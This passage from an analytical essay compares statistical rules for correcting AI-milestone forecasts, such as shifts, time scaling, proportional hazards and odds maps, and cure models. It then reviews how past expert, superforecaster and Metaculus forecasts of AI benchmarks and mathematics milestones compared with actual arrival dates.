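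Epidemic forecasting has a longer record. Rumack and colleagues recalibrated 27 influenza forecasters over nine seasons. They combined three versions of each forecast, one corrected with an empirical map, one corrected with a beta map and one left uncorrected, using the weights that scored best on past data. The mixture improved almost every forecaster's score for flu levels one to four weeks ahead, but only about three quarters of the scores for the season's start, peak week and peak level.

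Two of those three harder targets are dates, so they are the closer comparison for AI milestones. The targets were harder partly because forecasters already knew the answer late in a season, which made their forecasts look underconfident. A map that included those cases could wrongly narrow forecasts made before the peak. Records of AI forecasts have the same weakness if they include predictions updated just before a milestone arrived.

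Rumack and colleagues also found that a forecaster's errors could change direction during a season, because cautious forecasters predicted too little change both before and after the peak. They therefore built each map only from forecasts for similar weeks of other seasons. This still gave each map about 600 PIT values (eight seasons, seven weeks and eleven locations), though many were closely related.

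Including "no correction" in the mixture also works well for small samples. In the running example, giving it half the weight and the nine-value map the other half produces 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 3.8, 8.0 and 18.2 years. The median moves two years earlier instead of almost four. Shahroudi and Kull found in simulations that with very few cases in the tail, a full correction could make calibration worse even when there was a moderate error to fix. Making the correction smaller when there were fewer cases prevented much of this harm. Their method leaves the forecast unchanged when no past case falls in the tail.

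## How each correction changes the early and late tails

An analyst with a short record of past forecasts can usually estimate how far to move the median, but has few or no cases for checking the tails. The corrected tails therefore mostly reflect the correction rule the analyst picked.

To compare the rules, we can set each one to move the running example's median from 10 years to 7. This takes a shift of three years, a time factor of 0.7, a hazard multiplier of 2.36 or an odds multiplier of 2.92. *Using the spsurv R package for semi-parametric time-to-event analysis* (Panaro, Mayrink and Demarqui, 2026) describes time scaling, proportional hazards and proportional odds as models for answering different questions. Scaling compares waiting times, the hazards model compares the rate of arrival at each moment, and the odds model compares the odds of having arrived by each date. Multipliers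 that give the same median can therefore give different probabilities at every other date.

Each corrected probability equals the stated probability for some other date, which the table also gives. For example, with the three-year shift, arrival within 2 years gets the probability that the forecaster gave to arrival within 5 years.

| Correction (median 7 years) | Arrival within 2 years | Stated curve read at | Arrival after 20 years | Stated curve read at |
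|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (median 10 years) | 0.15% | Year 2 | 10% | Year 20 |
| Shift of 3 years | 10% | Year 5 | 6.2% | Year 23 |
| Time scaling by 0.7 | 1.0% | Year 2.9 | 2.6% | Year 28.6 |
| Spread halved in years | 0% | Year 0 | 0.9% | Year 36 |
| Log-time slope of 0.7 applied to every quantile | 0.05% | Year 1.7 | 0.3% | Year 44.8 |
| Proportional hazards, k = 2.36 | 0.34% | Year 2.3 | 0.4% | Year 41.2 |
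| Proportional odds, θ = 2.92 | 0.43% | Year 2.4 | 3.7% | Year 26.4 |
| Scaling by an uncertain factor centred on 0.7 | 4.5% | Year 4.0 | 7.7% | Year 21.6 |

In the last row, the factor has a log standard deviation of 0.5. Across the seven corrections, the chance of arrival within two years ranges from zero to 10%, and the chance of a wait longer than 20 years ranges from 0.3% to 7.7%.

### Arrival within two years

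The stated curve rises very steeply at the start, from 0.15% at year 2 to 1.0% at year 2.9 and 10% at year 5, so reading it at a slightly different year gives a very different probability. The shift adds three years to every date, which more than doubles a wait of two years. Scaling by 0.7 lengthens every wait by 43%, which adds less than a year at year 2 but more than eight years at year 20.

The shift puts 1.3 percentage points of probability in the past. Deleting them and rescaling the rest leaves 8.8%, still far more than any other rule gives.

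Applying the log-time slope to every quantile makes arrivals before about year 3 less likely than the forecaster said, as does halving the spread in years. Both corrections pull the early dates towards the new median by more than the median moves.

The probability maps raise the two-year chance only slightly. They multiply small stated probabilities by about 2.36 or 2.92, so a forecast that gives almost no chance of arrival within two years still gives almost none after the correction.

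Uncertainty about the scaling factor has a larger effect, raising the chance of arrival within two years from 1.0% at the central factor of 0.7 to 4.5% when averaged over all factors. The average is higher because low factors raise the chance much more than high factors reduce it. The chance is 8.2% at a factor of 0.42, one standard deviation lower in log terms, and 0.06% at 1.15, one standard deviation higher.

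These figures depend on the curve as well as on the rule. If the analyst replaces the lognormal with the gamma curve, the stated two-year chance is 1.7% instead of 0.15%. With the gamma curve and each rule reset to give a median of 7 years, the shift gives 15%, scaling 4.2%, the odds map 4.1% and the hazards map 3.5%. The shift still gives a very different result, but scaling and the two maps now give similar ones. Anyone who needs a two-year probability would do better to ask the forecaster for one than to infer it from a 10% date five years away.

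The choice of rule also matters less when the stated forecast is wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He defines it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, about 12 years away when he wrote, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. A lognormal through his 10% and 50% dates gives about a 5% chance of arrival within two years. Scaling by 0.7 raises this to 9%, less than double, whereas the same scaling multiplies the running example's two-year chance by seven. Shifting his forecast three years earlier would put a tenth of the distribution in the past.

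### A wait longer than 20 years

The ranking changes at year 20. The shift cuts the late tail only from 10% to 6.2%, because three extra years make little difference to a date so far away. Scaling uses the stated curve's value more than eight years after year 20, which leaves 2.6%. The two narrowing rules use its values at years 36 and 45, beyond which the forecaster put less than 1% of the probability.

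The hazards and odds maps gave nearly the same chance of arrival within two years, but their chances of a wait longer than 20 years differ by a factor of eight. The hazards map multiplies the rate of arrival by 2.36 throughout the wait, so its effect compounds. The corrected chance of a long wait is the stated chance raised to the power 2.36, which reduces 10% to 0.4% at year 20 and 2.1% to 0.01% at year 30.

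Under the odds map, the extra speed fades over time. *spsurv* (2020), an earlier paper on the software that Panaro and colleagues describe, recommends the proportional odds model for groups whose survival curves draw closer together over time without crossing. The corrected chance of waiting past a given year never falls below 1/2.92, or 34%, of the stated chance. The ratio is 37% at year 20 and 35% at year 30.

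Which of these is more believable depends on why the forecaster allowed for a long wait. If the late tail represents slow progress of the expected kind, faster progress should shrink it drastically. But the tail may represent a particular obstacle, such as the lack of a cheap robot hand. In that case, the early arrival of other milestones is weak evidence that developers will overcome the obstacle 2.36 times as fast, and the hazards map probably shrinks the tail too much.

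Scaling by an uncertain factor keeps more of the late tail than any other correction, leaving a 7.7% chance of waiting more than 20 years, because some of the possible factors are above 1. At a factor of 1.15, that chance is 15%.

### Milestones that never arrive

The running example reaches 100% eventually, so it hides a further difference between the rules. Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in patients who never relapse, using what they call cure models. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, use the mixture form

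S(t) = (1 − p) + p·Sᵤ(t),

where S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. For a milestone, 1 − p is the never mass, and Sᵤ(t) is the probability that a milestone which will arrive has not done so yet. A shift, a scaling factor or a change of spread alters only Sᵤ(t), so a never mass of 20% stays at 20%, apart from the small rise that rescaling after a shift can cause.

A probability map alters both parts. The reason is easiest to see in another cure model, which Lambert and Kreyenfeld (2023), in *Exogenous time-varying covariates in double additive cure survival model*, use to study when women have a first child. It sets

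S(t) = exp(−λF(t)),

where F(t) rises from 0 to 1 and λ is the total hazard over all time. As t grows, S(t) levels off at exp(−λ), which is the never mass. A never mass of 20% corresponds to λ = 1.61. The hazards map multiplies λ by 2.36, giving 3.79, and exp(−3.79) is 2.3%. The odds map instead raises the odds of eventual arrival from 4 to 11.7, which leaves 7.9%.

de Oliveira and Almeida (2026), in *A modified score function for monotone likelihood*, give λ a concrete meaning in a study of melanoma. Each patient has a random number of cells that could start a new tumour, with an average of λ, and a patient with none never relapses. Carried over to AI, λ is the average number of workable routes to a milestone, and the never mass is the chance that there are none. The hazards map then assumes that forecasters counted too few routes. In the melanoma model, an accelerated failure time term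 acts only on how long each route takes, so it can shorten the wait without making eventual arrival any more likely.

A record of early arrivals is not enough to distinguish these two mistakes. Lambert and Kreyenfeld warn that a lower risk during a limited follow-up may indicate only a delay, not a lasting difference. Conversely, many early arrivals may mean only that the achievable milestones came sooner. Milestones that still haven't arrived late in the record don't help either, since one that will never arrive looks the same as one that will arrive next year.

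Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule of thumb that follow-up is long enough to estimate a never share if fewer than 5% of the cases still without an event at the end would eventually have one. If a fifth of AI milestones never arrive and the rest follow the running example's curve, this would take about 35 years of follow-up, so a record that began in 2016 would have to run until about 2051. Their tutorial also cites a reanalysis of six cancer trials at two follow-up dates, in which early cure-model estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from later ones, in unpredictable directions. Until the AI record is much longer, any change to a forecaster's never mass will rest on judgement rather than an empirical estimate.

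### The 2026 expert panel's forecast for AGI

The spring 2026 forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a current example for trying the rules. The milestone arrives when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

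There is some reason to think the answers give dates that are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts and superforecasters had mostly underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. That doesn't establish the right correction for a forecast about 2050, and the factors below are only illustrative, taken from the running example, where they moved the median to 7 years.

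The experts' conditional median is 2050, 24 years away. Scaling that wait by 0.7 shortens it to about 17 years, which moves the median to about 2043. The lower and upper quartiles move from 2039 and 2065 to 2035 and 2053. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance of arrival before 2100 as the experts, and scaling moves their conditional median from 2047 to about 2041.

The probability maps depend on the unconditional probabilities, which are only rough. Panelists who think AGI is very likely this century probably also expect it sooner, so the median probability and the median date may come from different kinds of panelists.

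| | Stated | Shift of 3 years | Scaling by 0.7 | Hazards map | Odds map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 25% | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| By 2050 | 40% | 44% | 54% | 70% | 66% |
| By 2065 | 60% | 62% | 70% | 88% | 81% |
| After 2100 or never | 20% | At most 20% | At most 20% | 2% | 8% |

The shift and scaling figures use linear interpolation between the panel's dates. Those in the last row are upper limits, because part of the panel's 20% may represent arrivals soon after 2100, which a date correction would move into this century.

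The four corrections no longer share a median. The shift puts the overall median around 2054, scaling puts it around 2048, and both probability maps put it around 2042. The maps move the dates further here because the panel's forecast is wider than the one in the running example. An analyst who chose the hazards map because it had matched scaling on a narrower forecast would get a median six years earlier than scaling gives for this one.

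The maps also remove most of the 20% probability that remained after 2100, but the definition of AGI gives a reason to doubt this change. A laboratory might keep its best system off the market, the system might cost too much to run, or half the panel might still disagree about whether it meets the criteria. Faster technical progress would not necessarily remove any of these obstacles.

If the analyst treats the whole 20% as the probability that the milestone never arrives, and applies the maps only to the timing, the 2050 figures fall from 70% to 64% for the hazards map and from 66% to 60% for the odds map. The last row changes much more, from 2% and 8% back to 20%. If half of the 20% is the probability of never arriving and half is the probability of arriving after 2100, the last row becomes about 10.5% and 14%. The panel's answers don't show which split is right.

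### Planning for an early arrival or a long delay

Suppose a company can buy a precaution that helps only if the running example's milestone arrives within two years, and that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of arrival within two years is above 1%. It is clearly worth buying under the shift or the uncertain factor, but not under either probability map. Scaling by exactly 0.7 gives a chance of 1.03%, which is close to break-even. All these forecasts have the same median of about seven years, so the company can't decide from the median alone.

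For a project that takes five years, the corrections give much closer results. Ord uses the example of a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. In the running example, the seven corrections put the chance of arrival within five years between 17% and 34%, so a comparable project would keep between 66% and 83% of its value, a difference that would change few decisions.

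None of these corrections can settle the disagreement between forecasters about the chance of AGI within two years. A lognormal through the panel's 25% and 50% dates, with the 20% left out, gives a chance of about 0.25% within two years of the survey. The corrections that raise this figure take it to between 0.6% with the hazards map and about 3% with the shift. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. To reach even 35% by then, an analyst would have to multiply the panel's waiting times by about 0.08, which would effectively replace the panel's forecast with a different one. Someone planning two years ahead should therefore compare the two forecasts and the evidence for each before adjusting either.

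Ord recommends that governments and others prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He also thinks people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

The late tail matters most for projects whose value depends on a long delay. Under the panel's stated forecast, a programme that pays off only if AGI has not arrived by 2065 has a 40% chance of paying off. That chance is 30% with scaling, 19% with the odds map and 12% with the hazards map, so the programme's expected value is two and a half times as high with scaling as with the hazards map. If the cutoff is 2100 instead, the hazards map gives a 2% chance when applied to the whole forecast and a 20% chance when everything after 2100 is counted as never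 mass. This tenfold difference in value comes from an assumption about the never mass that cannot be tested against the dates of past arrivals.

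## How far off dated forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Forecasts of AI progress made between 2016 and 2020 were, on average, neither too early nor too late. Most forecasts made since 2021 have been too late, and AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. The same forecasters often gave dates that were too late for one kind of question and too early for another, so an average can hide large errors.

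### The 32 tasks of 2016

The longest record comes from the 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, which covered 32 narrow tasks. Levermore graded the tasks in February 2023 and counted 10 as achieved, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine by then. Asterisk, also grading in 2023, counted the same 10 plus writing a high-school history essay, and gave the year each was achieved.

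The total was about right because tasks that researchers expected soon tended to arrive late, while many that they expected in a decade arrived early. For the eleven tasks with medians of seven years or less, interpolating between the researchers' stated points gives about seven arrivals by early 2023, but Asterisk counts only five. For the fifteen tasks with medians of exactly ten years, interpolation gives about three, but six had arrived.

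The table lists the tasks with an arrival date, along with three that had not arrived by 2023 and two in mathematics that have arrived since. Each wait is the difference between two calendar years, so most could be off by several months.

| Task | Stated 10%, 50% and 90% points (years) | Achieved | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 2019 | 3 | 1.0 |
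| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 2021 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Sort lists much longer than those in training | 3, 5, 10 | 2022 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3, 5, 10 | 2022 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2, 7, 15 | 2023 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Write simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | 2021 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Rebuild a video scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 2021 | 5 | 0.5 |
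| Transcribe accented speech | 5, 10, 20 | 2022 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 2022 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 2022 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 5, 10, 15 | 2022 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | Not by 2023 | 7 or more | 1.7 or more |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2, 5, 10 | Not by 2023 | 7 or more | 1.4 or more |
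| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2, 5.5, 10 | Not by 2023 | 7 or more | 1.2 or more |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 15, 35, 55 | By September 2026 | 10.3 or less | 0.3 or less |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 10, 50, 90 | May 2026 | 10 | 0.2 |

The ratios of 0.5 and 0.6 overstate how early the ten-year tasks were, because they cover only the six of fifteen tasks that had arrived by 2023. Ten years had not yet passed, so any task that had arrived was early. Some of the other nine may turn out to be on time or late.

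Several ratios also depend on who judges whether a milestone has been reached. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum version of Levermore's post, one reader objected that AI was nowhere near the best human transcribers. A reader also counted translation at the level of a bilingual human as achieved, which Levermore had not. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players by 2019, but not the champions. Anyone who accepted that as good enough would record a wait of three years against a median forecast of five, so the milestone would count as earlier than forecast instead of later.

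The two mathematics tasks had among the longest forecasts in the survey, and nobody could test them in 2023. For the Putnam, a university contest, the best evidence comes from other mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI systems scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 35, which is gold-medal standard, in 2025. By September 2026 they were solving famous research problems. Such systems could very likely match the best undergraduates, so the wait was probably no more than 10.3 years, ending well before the researchers' 10% date of 2031.

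In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. A mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close. The disproof came at the date by which the survey had given the task a 10% chance of being achieved, 40 years before the median date. On a strict reading the task isn't complete, because Levermore describes it as both generating and proving top theorems, and humans had posed this conjecture.

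By 2022, researchers had already moved their forecast for the Putnam from 2051 to 2027, and for the theorems from 2066 to 2037. They moved their forecasts for most other tasks later, which made them less accurate. By Asterisk's count, nine tasks were achieved earlier than the 2022 respondents expected. Eight of these were achieved before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance.

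### Metaculus questions from 2019 to 2023

A better test of whole distributions comes from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress with prize money, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Most were about an amount on a given date, such as the best score on a test or the number of papers on a topic, so the analysis looked at where each result fell in the forecast distribution, which is again the PIT value. For amounts, a high PIT value means faster progress than expected, whereas for arrival dates it means slower progress.

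Across all the questions, the results were spread evenly through the stated distributions, as they would be for an unbiased forecaster. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. These errors cancelled in the total, as in the invented example of software and robot milestones.

The benchmark questions matter most for correcting forecasts of AI capabilities. The computing questions were partly about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing. An analyst who used the pooled record would not correct capability forecasts, even though forecasts ran late on the benchmark questions.

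The forecasters also allowed too little for very slow progress, at least on some questions. When a result fell below the forecast median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only a fifth of the results below the median would have been that low.

Forecasts were not detectably less accurate when more time passed between a question's closing and its resolution, but few of these periods were much longer than two years. The forecasts weren't especially good at any horizon. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with the site's average of 2.17 for such questions. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. In an earlier set of 34 AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020, Open Philanthropy again found no overall bias. Most of the 69 questions came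 due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about forecasting in the years since.

### Benchmarks and the Olympiad in the 2022 tournament

Forecasts that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 more clearly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that results on MATH, a set of competition problems, landed in the "far right tail" of the forecast distributions. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts from mid-2022 were close. The results a year later fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

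The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included the Olympiad question, allows a larger comparison. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI test results:

| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
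|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these are the chances of a result at least that good, a calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. The domain experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. But there were only four questions, and the same improvements in language models raised all four results.

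The tournament's participants were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about green technology, so their forecasts for the two needed corrections in opposite directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high.

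Across all the short-run questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the result doesn't establish that trend extrapolation is best for AI.

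### Turning a score error into a time error

Benchmark forecasts usually predict the score AI will reach by a given date, but correcting arrival dates requires knowing how far off the forecast was in time. To measure this, an analyst finds when AI reached the forecast score and divides the actual wait by the predicted one. If a forecaster expected a score of 60% after twelve months and AI reached it in six, the error ratio is 0.5.

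When only the starting and final scores are available, the analyst has to assume a path between them. A straight line in percentage points is a poor choice, because progress on a test is usually slow near zero, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. A common alternative is a straight line in log odds, L(s) = ln( s / (1 − s) ), where s is the score as a fraction. With s₀ for the starting score, f for the forecast and r for the result after T months, AI reached the forecast score after

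T × ( L(f) − L(s₀) ) / ( L(r) − L(s₀) ) months.

The AI Digest survey for 2025 supplies good examples. On Cybench, a test built from professional cybersecurity contests, the best score was 35% when respondents made their forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%. In log odds these scores are −0.62, 0.49 and 1.52, which gives

12 × (0.49 + 0.62) / (1.52 + 0.62) = 6.2 months.

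The forecast score arrived almost six months early, with an error ratio of 0.52. Applying the same method to the other benchmarks gives the figures below, based on scores from Epoch AI. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, isn't scored as a percentage, so its row uses a straight line. The revenue row assumes a constant growth rate from the true starting figure.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Months to reach the forecast level | Error ratio |
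|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 11.3 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | About 17, at the same pace | 1.4 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 6.2 | 0.52 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 8.7 | 0.73 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 11.9 | 0.99 |
| AI company revenue | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 7.1 | 0.59 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was among the better ones in score, off by only seven percentage points, but it was off by about five months in time. The Cybench forecast missed by 20 points but was off by only slightly more time. Scores rise slowly near the top of a test, so a small difference there can take months to close.

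The SWE-bench figure is also the least certain. Measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model had reached by the end of 2024, the wait becomes 25 months. If mistakes in the test keep scores from rising much above 90%, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, progress towards 88% would slow more than the formula allows for. When AI hasn't yet reached the forecast score, it is safer to record only that the wait exceeded twelve months.

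FrontierMath's near-perfect error ratio depends on when people answered. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that the median forecast from people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 was already out of date by the end of 2024, when o3 scored 24%. The score they expected in a year came within weeks, so their error ratio is close to zero. The overall median looks accurate because later respondents had already seen o3's score.

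The 421 respondents came mostly from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Even this unusually bullish group underestimated revenue and progress on cybersecurity tasks. They overestimated public concern, with a median forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

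### The expert panel and Todd's tally

More typical experts did worse on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, along with superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

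That is an enormous error in time, but it is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader commented below the institute's post. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The number of problems AI systems could solve collectively therefore rose from three to five, a much smaller increase than the best single score's rise from one to five. The forecast was still far too low. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

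Todd took part in the panel and published a tally of his own and others' forecasts in October 2026. In 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Linear interpolation in log odds between his two forecasts gives 94% in early 2030, so AI reached that score more than three years early, after about a quarter of the expected wait. Most other panelists had expected even slower progress.

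Shorter-range forecasts were too late by months. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability, on METR's measure, by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of that year, but they had already reached $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which was too fast on several other measures, put its leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

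Todd says some of his errors arose because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. This was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, and it would have looked good if progress had slowed. His tally covers only about 18 months of unusually quick progress, and one such period can make many forecasts look bad at once.

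AI also improved at forecasting faster than the statistician Nate Silver expected. In a podcast episode, he expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Cowen's estimate was much closer. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

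Months earlier, in a panel survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the test's human benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's summary of that survey misrepresents the full report. The July result was a statistical tie rather than a win, so it doesn't settle the 2028 forecast.

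### Famous problems in mathematics

Measured in years, the largest errors are in forecasts about unsolved mathematical problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey in the series that began in 2016. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

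On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In November AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The researchers had expected to wait almost 30 years, but Navier–Stokes took less than two, an error ratio of about 0.06.

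Todd's paraphrase doesn't fully specify which problems count, but this hardly affects the ratio. If a less famous problem counts, the unit distance conjecture puts the arrival in May 2026 or earlier, and the ratio is 0.05 or less. If only a Millennium Prize Problem with a machine-checked proof counts, the arrival is in November and the ratio is about 0.065. On any of these readings, researchers overestimated the wait by a factor of at least 15.

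AI has contributed to progress on many open problems in mathematics. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a review from August 2026, found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which only 103 remained fully open. The solved problems included one that Karol Borsuk posed in 1933.

Other groups forecast earlier dates for similar events, but those dates were also too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the expert panel's median probability of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, was 60% by 2040. Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. A straight line between the two reaches 50% in about 2038. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

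Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a median forecast of December 2035 and a 26.5% probability of resolving before 2030, from only 17 forecasters. The question also requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Journals can take years to publish a major proof, so the question may resolve well after AI gains the ability. Scoring the forecast by publication date would understate how late it was about the ability itself.

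A few people did expect rapid progress. According to Todd, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy observed that computers had overtaken humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, people took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two data points, but it now looks conservative. His success is weak evidence for the method, because people remember the bold extrapolations that worked.

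The table lists the later forecasts for which both an expected and an actual date are available. The ratio for the expert panel's mathematics forecast is approximate because the forecast's median is interpolated.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Expected (median) | Arrived | Years early | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Theorem worthy of a top journal | 2037 | May 2026 | 11 | 0.25 |
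| AI researchers, December 2024 | Famous unsolved mathematical problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 | 0.06 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2038 | September 2026 | About 12 | About 0.1 |
| Todd, 2025 | 94% on FrontierMath | Early 2030 | September 2026 | More than 3 | About 0.25 |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | End of 2030 | Within weeks | 5 | Near 0 |

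These five are a biased sample of what people expected from AI, because only milestones that arrived early have an arrival date so far. Three of them concern mathematical research and a fourth concerns a mathematics test, so they mostly reflect one burst of progress. The bias matters less for the December 2024 survey, because even a forecaster who had allowed for surprises would rarely see a milestone with a median forecast of 30 years arrive within two.

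### Company leaders

Forecasts since 2021 have tended to be too late, with the main exception being those from people who run AI companies. Todd found that these leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that a reader who took "six months" from a company leader to mean six to 18 months would have done well, which corresponds to error ratios between 1 and 3.

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That hadn't happened by September, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), so the error ratio is above 1 even for the later end of his range. The exact ratio depends partly on whose code is counted, since AI can write nearly all of the code at one laboratory long before it does across the software industry.

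AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this prediction as one of four misses among the five it had settled by September 2026. Two of the other misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth was AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The only correct prediction was the Olympiad gold. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so a low success rate is expected, and "joining the workforce" is vague enough that another judge might have graded it differently.

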